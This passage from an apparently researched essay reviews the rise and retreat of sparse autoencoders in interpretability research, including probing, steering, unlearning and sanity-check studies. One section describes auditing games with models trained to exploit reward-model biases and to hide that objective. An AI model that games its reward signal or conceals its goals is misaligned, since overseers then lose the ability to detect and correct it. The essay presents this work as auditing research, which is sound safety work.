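How much scientists communicate also affects how long a field keeps testing competing methods. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews computer models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists repeatedly choose whichever method looks best to them and share the results with their contacts. A chance run of poor results can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members have fewer contacts are slower but find the better method more often, because some members haven't heard about the poor results and keep testing it.

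Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a flawed study by Palmer convinced doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most researchers concentrated on stomach acid. The field only accepted that bacteria cause most ulcers after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s. *Better than Best* describes a similar danger in simulated groups that search for solutions to a complex problem. If members always adopt the best solution, the group may get stuck with a mediocre one. The group does better if members accept solutions that merely improve on their own, because it then explores a wider range before settling.

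Pursuing several approaches at once also has a drawback, since some people must spend their time on worse methods. Wu and O'Connor cite Rosenstock and colleagues, who object to Zollman's result on the grounds that restricting communication helps most on hard problems, which are also the ones where scientists most need one another's data. Wu and O'Connor would rather have funders give most of their money to the most promising approach and smaller amounts to others. They also suggest long-term grants for laboratories that pursue less popular ideas and can't easily change direction.

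Mechanistic interpretability researchers are closely connected, so nearly all of them soon hear about an early success or a prominent failure. Academic language researchers, a separate community with longer experience of probes, may have protected the field somewhat from concentrating on one method. Charities that fund interpretability could have done so too, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid for the largest SAE projects themselves, so no outside funder could spread their effort over other methods.

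## The view that the retreat went too far

Researchers may have given up on SAEs too early. People who think so argue that the 2025 tests showed SAEs to be weak at one kind of task, and that many researchers then lost interest in using them for anything, partly because a respected team had done so first.

### An overcorrection

Garriga-Alonso considers the retreat from SAEs an overcorrection. In the same essay, he credits Nanda's mentoring with much of the method's popularity. He writes that researchers were excited about SAEs in 2023 and even more so in 2024, and that the turning point came when Google DeepMind's team announced its disappointment with them. Since then, people have told him that SAEs don't work, implying that he should study something else.

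If Nanda's enthusiasm drew young researchers to SAEs, his change of mind could also have drawn them away, whatever the results of their own experiments. But the essay's only evidence is conversations, and it lists reasons for discontent that did not depend on DeepMind. SAEs still explained only about 80% of the variance in activations. Heap and colleagues had found that the usual way of training and labelling SAEs seemed to work just as well on models with random weights. Sharkey's group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and started to decompose models' weights instead of their activations.

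The essay does contain one sign that the news lost detail as it spread. Garriga-Alonso writes that DeepMind's team was stopping work on SAEs, but Smith and colleagues had written that SAEs would remain in their toolkit and that they were "not committing to giving up" on them. If even a defender of SAEs thought the decision was more drastic than it was, people who had only heard about the post could easily have thought so too. They would then have been reacting to DeepMind's choice without weighing its evidence, as people do in a cascade.

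SAEs never helped Garriga-Alonso's own research, which was on small networks that he could analyse by hand. He still defends them because many latents make sense and because he thinks researchers can work around the reconstruction error. They can write an activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + e, and measure how much each latent and e contribute to the model's answer. If e contributes little, the latents explain that answer well, even if the SAE reconstructs other activations badly. Otherwise, the researcher knows that something is missing.

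He also suggests improvements, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or training that choice with reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that these would work. They are a reason for some people to keep trying, but a weak reason to return to 2024 levels of investment.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley give a more specific reason to think people drew the wrong lesson. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detecting texts about dogs, or making a model flatter its users less, starts with a known concept, while finding out which properties of a headline attract clicks is meant to produce one. The "unknowns" can be familiar concepts. Everybody understands surprise, but a researcher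 may not know that it predicts clicks.

The failures in probing, steering and unlearning all involved known concepts, and Peng and colleagues think SAEs have an inherent disadvantage in such tasks. A classifier that uses an SAE's reconstruction has less information than one that uses the original activation. In steering, SAEs have to compete with simply asking the model to mention a concept, and companies train models to follow such instructions.

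The argument about information only shows that the best possible classifier can do at least as well with the original activations. A linear probe is not the best possible classifier, and when labelled examples are scarce, it might still learn more easily from a short list of relevant latents. DeepMind's team had hoped for something close to this, and had to run the experiment to find out that it didn't happen.

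One reader of DeepMind's post thought the experiment was unfair to SAEs for another reason. The team had started with a human definition of harmful intent, but an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different version. The reader argued that understanding the model's version is necessary for predicting its behaviour, but matters less for making it behave well by human standards. The reader proposed testing instead whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

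Peng and colleagues have softened their position on known concepts. In the original title of their 2025 preprint, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, they advised using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". Their 2026 version drops the second half of that title and mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts too, especially when cost matters.

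DeepMind's team largely agreed with the distinction. Its March 2025 post had already listed generating hypotheses about labelled texts as a promising result, and Nanda wrote in the exchange with Marks that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery. He leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much discovery is worth. If a researcher was using SAEs for discovery, neither side's evidence justified giving them up because of the probing results.

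### Why a probe cannot find what nobody labelled

A linear probe's direction depends entirely on its labels, so without labels there is nothing to fit.

Trying every possible set of labels would not reveal which ones correspond to a concept. Twenty texts can be marked positive or negative in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. With so few texts and activations thousands of numbers long, a probe could fit nearly all of these labellings perfectly, including the meaningless ones. An SAE avoids this problem because it is trained without labels.

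A researcher could also train a probe directly on the outcome, such as whether a headline gets clicks. The probe might predict clicks well, but its single direction would mix everything that affects them. Suppose half of ordinary headlines get clicks, surprise raises that share by 20 percentage points, and asking the reader a question lowers it by 20.

| Headline | Share that do well | Probe's reading | "Surprise" latent | "Question" latent |
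|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising, no question | 70% | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprising question | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary question | 30% | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe gives the same score to a surprising question as to a headline that is neither surprising nor a question. Someone who read only its highest-scoring headlines would probably notice that they were surprising, but might not notice that none were questions. If an SAE had learned a latent for each property, which it may not have, the researcher could use it to estimate the two effects separately.

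When one pattern dominates, reading the examples a probe scores highest can be enough to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets this way, without SAEs. A language model can also read examples and propose concepts, so SAEs must beat this method as well as probes at discovering concepts.

The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out cases where people know the concept but have no examples that isolate it. Marks's example is a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what they believe. If the two always match in the training data, labels for "correct answer" cannot distinguish them. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people made a serious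 effort to create the missing data.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The most detailed positive evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers who wrote the position paper. It describes a method called HypotheSAEs, which turns each text in a dataset into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and trains a small TopK SAE with about a thousand latents on these embeddings. A regression then predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty adjusted until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights. Finally, GPT-4o compares ten texts on which a latent is strongly active with ten on which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

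A latent may predict the outcome even if its description doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the description can lose, for outcomes between 0 and 1:

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

S is the difference in average outcome between texts that have the property and texts that don't. The number m is how often the latent is active when the description applies, or how often the description applies when the latent is active, whichever is smaller. The number q is the share of texts where the latent is inactive, or the share where the description doesn't apply, whichever is smaller.

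Suppose a latent is active on 5% of texts and separates outcomes by 0.30. If both agreement shares are 90%, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.19. At 70% agreement, δ exceeds 0.30 and the formula gives no guarantee. The method therefore generates several descriptions of each latent and keeps the one that best agrees with the latent.

Movva and colleagues tested the method by using text to predict three outcomes: which of two headlines from the website Upworthy got more clicks, how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant on Yelp, and which party the speaker belonged to in speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. GPT-4o-mini marked which hypotheses applied to each text kept out of training. A regression using all 20 hypotheses then tested which ones added to the prediction. Because they were testing 20 at once, the researchers required a p-value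 below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05.

The HypotheSAEs paper compared its method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

| Method | Significant, headlines | Significant, reviews | Significant, speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
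|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The SAE method found nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as the next best method. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better overall, explaining about 78% of the variance compared with 76% for the SAE method. But some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses nearly restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal as a whole. The SAE method's hypotheses were often more specific and mentioned food poisoning or dishonest business practices. They were still less varied than their number suggests, since six of the 15 for restaurants are about bad service or rude staff.

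The method also added to earlier research on the same data. Economists had published 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 hypotheses remained significant in a regression that also included the phrases.

This is good evidence that SAEs can beat serious baselines at discovery, though the baselines date from the GPT-4o era. Today's much stronger language models might propose better hypotheses directly, but they would also describe latents better. The experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a language model works, because the SAEs were trained on embeddings to find patterns in text. A social scientist may not need the embedding model to use a latent's direction, as long as the resulting hypothesis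 holds on new texts.

Other researchers have developed the approach further. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate body of text and adds formal statistical tests for many concepts at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other factors, such as a text's date, when choosing latents. This work continued after DeepMind's announcement, in fields where it mattered less whether SAEs could detect harmful prompts.

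### Searching a model for a hidden goal

Peng and colleagues' other main example concerns a model's own workings. Researchers at Anthropic studied how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Using a relative of the SAE, they found a latent for "rabbit" that was active as soon as the first line was finished, which they could see without having to suspect planning in advance. They then confirmed by intervening that the model had planned the rhyme.

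Safety researchers would like to discover unwanted plans in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. For instance, if a reward model overrated long answers, the chatbot would lengthen its answers even when this did not help the user. The game suits the argument for SAEs because auditors who don't know the objective have no examples to train a probe on.

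Google DeepMind's team praised the exercise but noted that the auditors had received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents used to plant the objective, so some of the solutions were essentially a sophisticated search of the training data. The team thought it highly unclear whether this would work on a real hidden goal. Marks, whose work included the auditing game, agreed that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, had proved a good baseline, but concluded mainly that interpretability as a whole was less necessary for the task than researchers had thought.

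Searching the data works when somebody has written documents about the hidden goal. If a goal arises by accident in training, there may be no such documents, and a method that examines the model itself could have an advantage. The exercise could not show whether SAEs have that advantage, because its goal was planted.

In December 2025 researchers rebuilt the model with Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B and released it along with its training data. Automated tests did not reveal the rebuilt model's objective. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs also failed, whereas a latent from an SAE for the original Llama model revealed it. This supports using SAEs when auditors have no training data to search. But the study was brief and covered only one model, and the researchers knew what a relevant latent would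 look like because they had planted the objective themselves.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates them with 13 different sets of tools, some of which include SAEs or steering vectors. A tool can turn up relevant evidence and still not help, because the agent may not recognise the evidence or follow it up. A poor result may therefore be due to the agent rather than the tool, and an SAE that doesn't help today's agents might help a more capable one.

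### Judging understanding by task scores

Some critics object to the tests themselves. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes two measures of success. One is whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works, and the other is whether a method improves a chosen number, such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. A method can do well by either measure and badly by the other.

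The post argues that DeepMind's pragmatic approach tries to judge research by both understanding and measured performance, but ends up using only performance. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals, then have to compete with simpler methods that skip this work. Only projects that beat the simpler methods survive, whether or not they taught anyone anything. The post recommends committing either to understanding models or to improving measured performance.

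The post's main example is a method from Anthropic, published in May 2026, that trains Claude to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warned that the translation may describe things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the text. According to the post, the method could therefore fail by both measures. This shows that a method can miss both goals, but not that practical tests displaced a better way of understanding models.

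DeepMind's team had addressed the general objection in December 2025, arguing that tasks can test understanding, as the auditing game does. A task can be as simple as using an explanation to predict what will happen when researchers change something in the model, then checking the prediction. The team was happy for researchers on exploratory projects to follow their curiosity first and choose the task afterwards. It also accepted that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries.

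This answers the claim that scores can't measure understanding, but a good score has to depend on understanding how the model works internally. In the auditing game, someone could find the hidden goal by searching the documents and learn nothing about how the model represents it. Predicting what the model will do when researchers switch off a particular latent would test that understanding more directly. Detecting harmful prompts was a fair test of one use of SAEs, but a probe could get the best score without anyone learning how the model recognises harm.

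## Could the negative results have come earlier?

The best-known tests of SAEs against simpler methods appeared between October 2024 and March 2025, more than a year after the first SAE papers. If researchers could have run easy and decisive tests in 2023 but didn't, that strengthens the argument that they followed prestige. If they needed better tools first, the delay fits the view that SAEs were a reasonable bet.

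### A cheap test on film reviews

One of Dan Hendrycks's mentees in MATS's autumn 2023 cohort ran a simple early test, using SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* reports that linear probes did consistently worse on the latents than on the original activations. Because of this result, the participant did not go on to test steering.

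The test needed only about a thousand labelled reviews and existing SAEs, but it was not decisive. A reader who tried the code found that in layer 2 the same two latents were active on every review, so the probe had only two numbers to use. The SAE had learned to reconstruct ordinary text, and neither latent was necessarily related to sentiment. The reader concluded that an SAE would need very high fidelity to be useful on such a narrow kind of text. In 2023 it was reasonable to hope that larger and better SAEs would reach that fidelity.

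Few people seem to have noticed the result. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from the autumn of 2024. In one, SAE latents were worse than the model's own neurons at separating geographic facts, and the other was about removing knowledge from a model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. Conmy was one of the eight researchers who later announced Google DeepMind's change of direction. The team started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This ruled out lucky guesses but left only 172 questions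 for the older of the two models.

The team looked for latents that were often active on dangerous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one became active, they set it to a negative value. Setting it to zero did almost nothing. In one example, they set a latent for evolution and natural selection to increasingly negative values while the model answered a question about bats and antibiotic resistance. The model kept choosing the right answer until the latent reached about −10, and by −20 the model put almost all the probability on a wrong one.

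The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers to disrupt the model's activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method could remove about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot. By March 2025 other researchers had replied with *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

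### Anthropic's classifiers

In October 2024 Anthropic published a small study more favourable to SAEs, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

To help the SAEs, the team trained them on extra biology text. They also used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, not just at the last token. With both changes, the latents did as well as the original activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model, but slightly worse on a dataset from human writers. The SAEs had their largest advantage when the team translated the model-written prompts into other languages and into base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The classifier on latents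 then had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on activations.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error. It did about as well as the others, which is an awkward result for SAEs. The team did not investigate this further, but suggested that shrinkage might leave a small remnant of every feature in the error.

Kantamneni and colleagues disputed the advantage for SAEs by improving the baseline. Anthropic had used the highest value across the prompt for both SAE latents and individual entries of the activations. Although this treated both the same way, it favoured the SAE. A classifier can use a latent's highest value to detect whether a concept came up anywhere in the prompt, but it can learn very little from the highest value of a single activation entry, because single entries seldom have a meaning of their own.

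The better baseline was an attention-pooled probe, which learns two directions, q and v. For each token's activation xₜ, the product xₜ·v measures how strongly the concept is present and xₜ·q determines how much the token counts:

Score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, with concept readings of 0 and 4. A plain average gives a score of 2. But if xₜ·q is 0 for the first token and 3 for the second, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the score is 3.8. The probe can therefore detect one harmful phrase in an otherwise harmless prompt without an SAE.

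On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's highest value beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention-pooled probe to the baselines, this fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's team had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but had not tried it. Kantamneni and colleagues could not get Anthropic's dataset, so they could not rule out that SAEs had an advantage on it.

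### Probing on 113 datasets

The main experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with the *Gemma Scope* SAEs and replicated the core results on a Llama model. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these classifiers with five baselines trained on the original activations, including ordinary linear probes and small neural networks.

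They wanted to know whether SAEs would help somebody who already had the baselines. So for each task they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding an option can lower the test score. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, a person with both will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test.

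With plenty of clean data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Nobody had expected SAEs to win there. The team's hope was that a short list of meaningful latents would help when ordinary probes struggle, so they also tried four harder conditions:

- They reduced the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They made one class much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples.
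- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on data that differed from the training data, for example in another language.

SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in the first three conditions. In the last, which used eight datasets, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

One task shows why. The classifier had to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the team then translated the test sentences into French. The best latent scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Nobody would have guessed this from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

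The team also tried something close to what Marks had asked for, using an understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. They had OpenAI's o1 model read descriptions of eight latents for each of three tasks and rank them by relevance, then removed the ones that seemed irrelevant. This raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the classifiers had lost on the unfamiliar data. The trial was small and depended on a language model's judgement.

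A reader of the researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, objected that they had used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. If the model represents a concept clearly only in another layer, a baseline can still combine many weak clues, but a classifier limited to a few latents can't. Someone replied that this does favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

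### Steering towards 500 concepts

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a large scale. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of *Gemma Scope* latents and used a language model to write texts about them. Each method then had to detect each concept in new texts and make Gemma 2 work it into its answers. A judge model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method couldn't succeed by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

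| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection score is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because most of the shortfall came from the labels rather than the latents. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best fitted their training examples, instead of the one with the matching label, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. They acknowledged that the labels often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. But even 0.917 was barely better than the 0.914 scored by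 counting words.

Choosing a latent that was better at detecting a concept did not improve steering. But SAEs still steered better than linear probes, and the difference between averages beat SAEs on only 59% of concepts. Simply asking the model to mention the concept beat nearly all the methods that add a direction to activations, by a much larger margin.

The steering result also depended on how researchers chose the latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled them with a different procedure, based on labelled examples, and came close to the LoRA score on the same test. That would put SAEs well ahead of the difference between averages, though still behind prompting's original score. Nobody showed this for more than a year, which is a reason to be careful about calling any of these tests decisive.

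### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol (2025) ran the test that needed the fewest new tools. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so SAE latents from it shouldn't look like evidence of learned concepts.

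"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. A judge then saw passages with some tokens marked and had to say whether the marks fitted the description. For the largest model, the judge did about equally well whether the weights were trained or random. It did little better than chance on a control in which every token received fresh random numbers as input, so the test does not give every SAE a high score. Trained and random models may have scored similarly partly because text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

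The latents did differ in kind. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Given this difference, Heap and colleagues claimed only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs find something real in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing real there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later returned to random baselines.

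Anthropic's team had run a similar control in October 2023 and passed it, but on a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random weights in the smallest models that narrowed in larger ones. If Cunningham's team had run this control on Pythia-70M in 2023, the result would probably have been reassuring.

### How long the tests had to wait

| Date | Event | Months since September 2023 |
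|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 0 |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind reports SAEs for models up to Gemma 7B | 7 |
| May 2024 | Anthropic reports SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 |
| August 2024 | *Gemma Scope* gives outsiders SAEs for Gemma 2 | 11 |
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge, and Anthropic's classifiers | 13 |
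| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues on steering, Heap and colleagues on random networks | 16 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues on probing | 17 |
| 26 March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce DeepMind's decision | 18 |

Outsiders could not use *Gemma Scope* for the first 11 of the 17 months between the first SAE paper and the large probing study, because it did not exist yet. The comparisons that used it came two to six months after its release, which is quick for research that involves building a new test.

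A lack of labelled data seldom prevented earlier tests. Datasets for probing had existed for years, and a language model could write new examples for almost nothing. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for all 500 concepts cost under five dollars. The test on removing knowledge was an exception, because its questions and the RMU baseline both date from 2024. It also required a model that knew some biology, and even Gemma 2B reliably answered only about one in seven of the questions.

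The SAEs themselves were harder to get because they required a lot of computing. Cunningham's team relied on donated computing and free credits from OpenAI even for its small models.

Researchers could have run the test on random networks without waiting for released SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained their own on 100 million tokens each, about an eightieth of what DeepMind used for its larger *Gemma Scope* SAEs. The Pythia models and a method for scoring descriptions were both available in 2023. The cheaper scoring method that Heap and colleagues used appeared only in October 2024, but somebody with a moderate budget could have run a smaller version of the test a year earlier.

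The companies could have tested SAEs sooner than outsiders. By April 2024, Google DeepMind had SAEs for a model with 7 billion parameters, and probes take very little compute to train. The probing study, which two DeepMind researchers co-authored, came ten months later, and the announcement came a month after that. Anthropic published its comparison of SAEs with probes five months after its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

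### Why researchers measured reconstruction instead

Anthropic's team had looked for a better measure from the start. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had spent quite some time searching for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. They first tried the total information needed to describe both the SAE and the data, but this sometimes favoured SAEs with hundreds of active latents over sparser ones, and it did not generally match their judgement of which latents made sense. They settled on reading latents by hand, counting how often each latent was active, measuring reconstruction error, and checking the method on toy models with known features.

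Of these, reconstruction error was the easiest for others to adopt. A computer can measure it on any model without labels or human judgement, and two groups can compare their results on one graph. Almost any sensible change in training also moves it a little, so researchers get steady feedback. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them between 26 April and 31 July 2024. During those months, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposed judging SAEs on specific tasks by comparing them with features computed using labels.

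When Kantamneni and colleagues compared all eight designs on probing, the newer ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points to a similar pattern in *SAEBench*, where newer designs did not consistently do better on most of the practical tasks.

Reconstruction can improve without making an SAE more useful. Suppose the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. One SAE explains 80% of the variance and keeps that direction, while another explains 90% but loses it. The second has half the reconstruction error, but a classifier that depends on the direction will only work with the first. A probe on the original activations can find the direction however little variance it accounts for, because the probe is trained on labels that mark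 which prompts are harmful.

Sparsity can also hurt performance on the task. Designers tried to rebuild activations with fewer active latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes. On mostly English text, a latent that responds only to the English words "living room" may help rebuild activations as well as one that represents the idea in every language.

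### Missing tools or missing incentives

For outsiders, the delay looks fairly normal. They got good SAEs in August 2024 and had serious comparisons within half a year. Several people who had built or promoted SAEs helped produce those comparisons.

Fair comparisons were also hard to design. Kantamneni and his co-author Joshua Engels say their own early results misled them several times. SAEs seemed to win on some noisy datasets until they stopped  
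choosing the best method by its test score. Using the highest value of each latent looked promising until they built the attention-pooled probe. They had already published a more positive preliminary post. A hurried test in 2023 might have favoured SAEs for the same reasons.

But the tools can't explain why companies that had SAEs in the spring of 2024 mostly compared them with other SAEs. A new design with lower reconstruction error was a clear, publishable result, whereas researchers could always blame a failed application on an immature method. Kantamneni and Engels admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were discouraged when the gains disappeared. They decided only later that a rigorous negative result was also a contribution. Students with less support may have dropped such projects, as happened with the film review test after a single post.

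It's less clear that deference to Anthropic caused this. DeepMind's team did spend part of early 2024 checking Anthropic's advice on training. But *Towards Monosemanticity* expressed dissatisfaction with its own measures, which a close reader would have noticed. Researchers' shared preference for problems with quick numerical feedback explains the choice of reconstruction error at least as well, and would have had the same effect if a less famous group had introduced the method.

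An earlier test by one of the companies would probably have given the same answer. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including the original from October 2023, and more than a year of improvements had made no clear difference to probing. In April 2024, however, people could reasonably have replied to a negative result that the next SAEs would do better, and only tests on those SAEs could have shown otherwise.

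## Do SAEs find what the model actually uses?

Researchers may have had good reasons to try SAEs in 2023 even if latents turn out to have little to do with how language models work. Moving away from SAEs may also have been right even if researchers did it for poor reasons. The practical tests of 2024 and 2025 don't settle whether SAEs find what the model uses, because a latent could match something in the model and still not help detect harmful prompts. Studies from 2026 tested the match more directly, and some of the latest cast doubt on whether researchers needed SAEs at all.

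### Artificial data with known features

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Like Sharkey's group in 2022, they began with artificial activations, but they made the problem harder. They placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. That is 32 times as many directions as dimensions, where Sharkey's group had used twice as many, and it is closer to the ratio in dictionaries people train on real models. They also gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

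An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. In one test, where every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs, including JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the features they found were almost all among the most common.

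However, the artificial problem may be harder than the real one. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the other 19 active features disturb the reading of any one feature by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 of its strength. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the same calculation would give 0.26 if 160 features were active at once. Nobody knows how many features are actually active, so this comparison is rough.

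Recovery also depends heavily on the sparsity setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers raised the number of active latents from 20 to 50. With a real model, a researcher could choose a poor setting without noticing.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov's team then moved to real activations, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were partly random:

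- With a frozen decoder, the columns of the dictionary are random directions that training cannot change. Only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine what each latent responds to are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

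The team tried the soft-frozen version because it had noticed that in ordinary training the loss levels off early, while the columns are still close to their random starting directions. Training one of these SAEs took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so many groups could have run this control.

| Score | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
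| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing score measures whether researchers can use latents to change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

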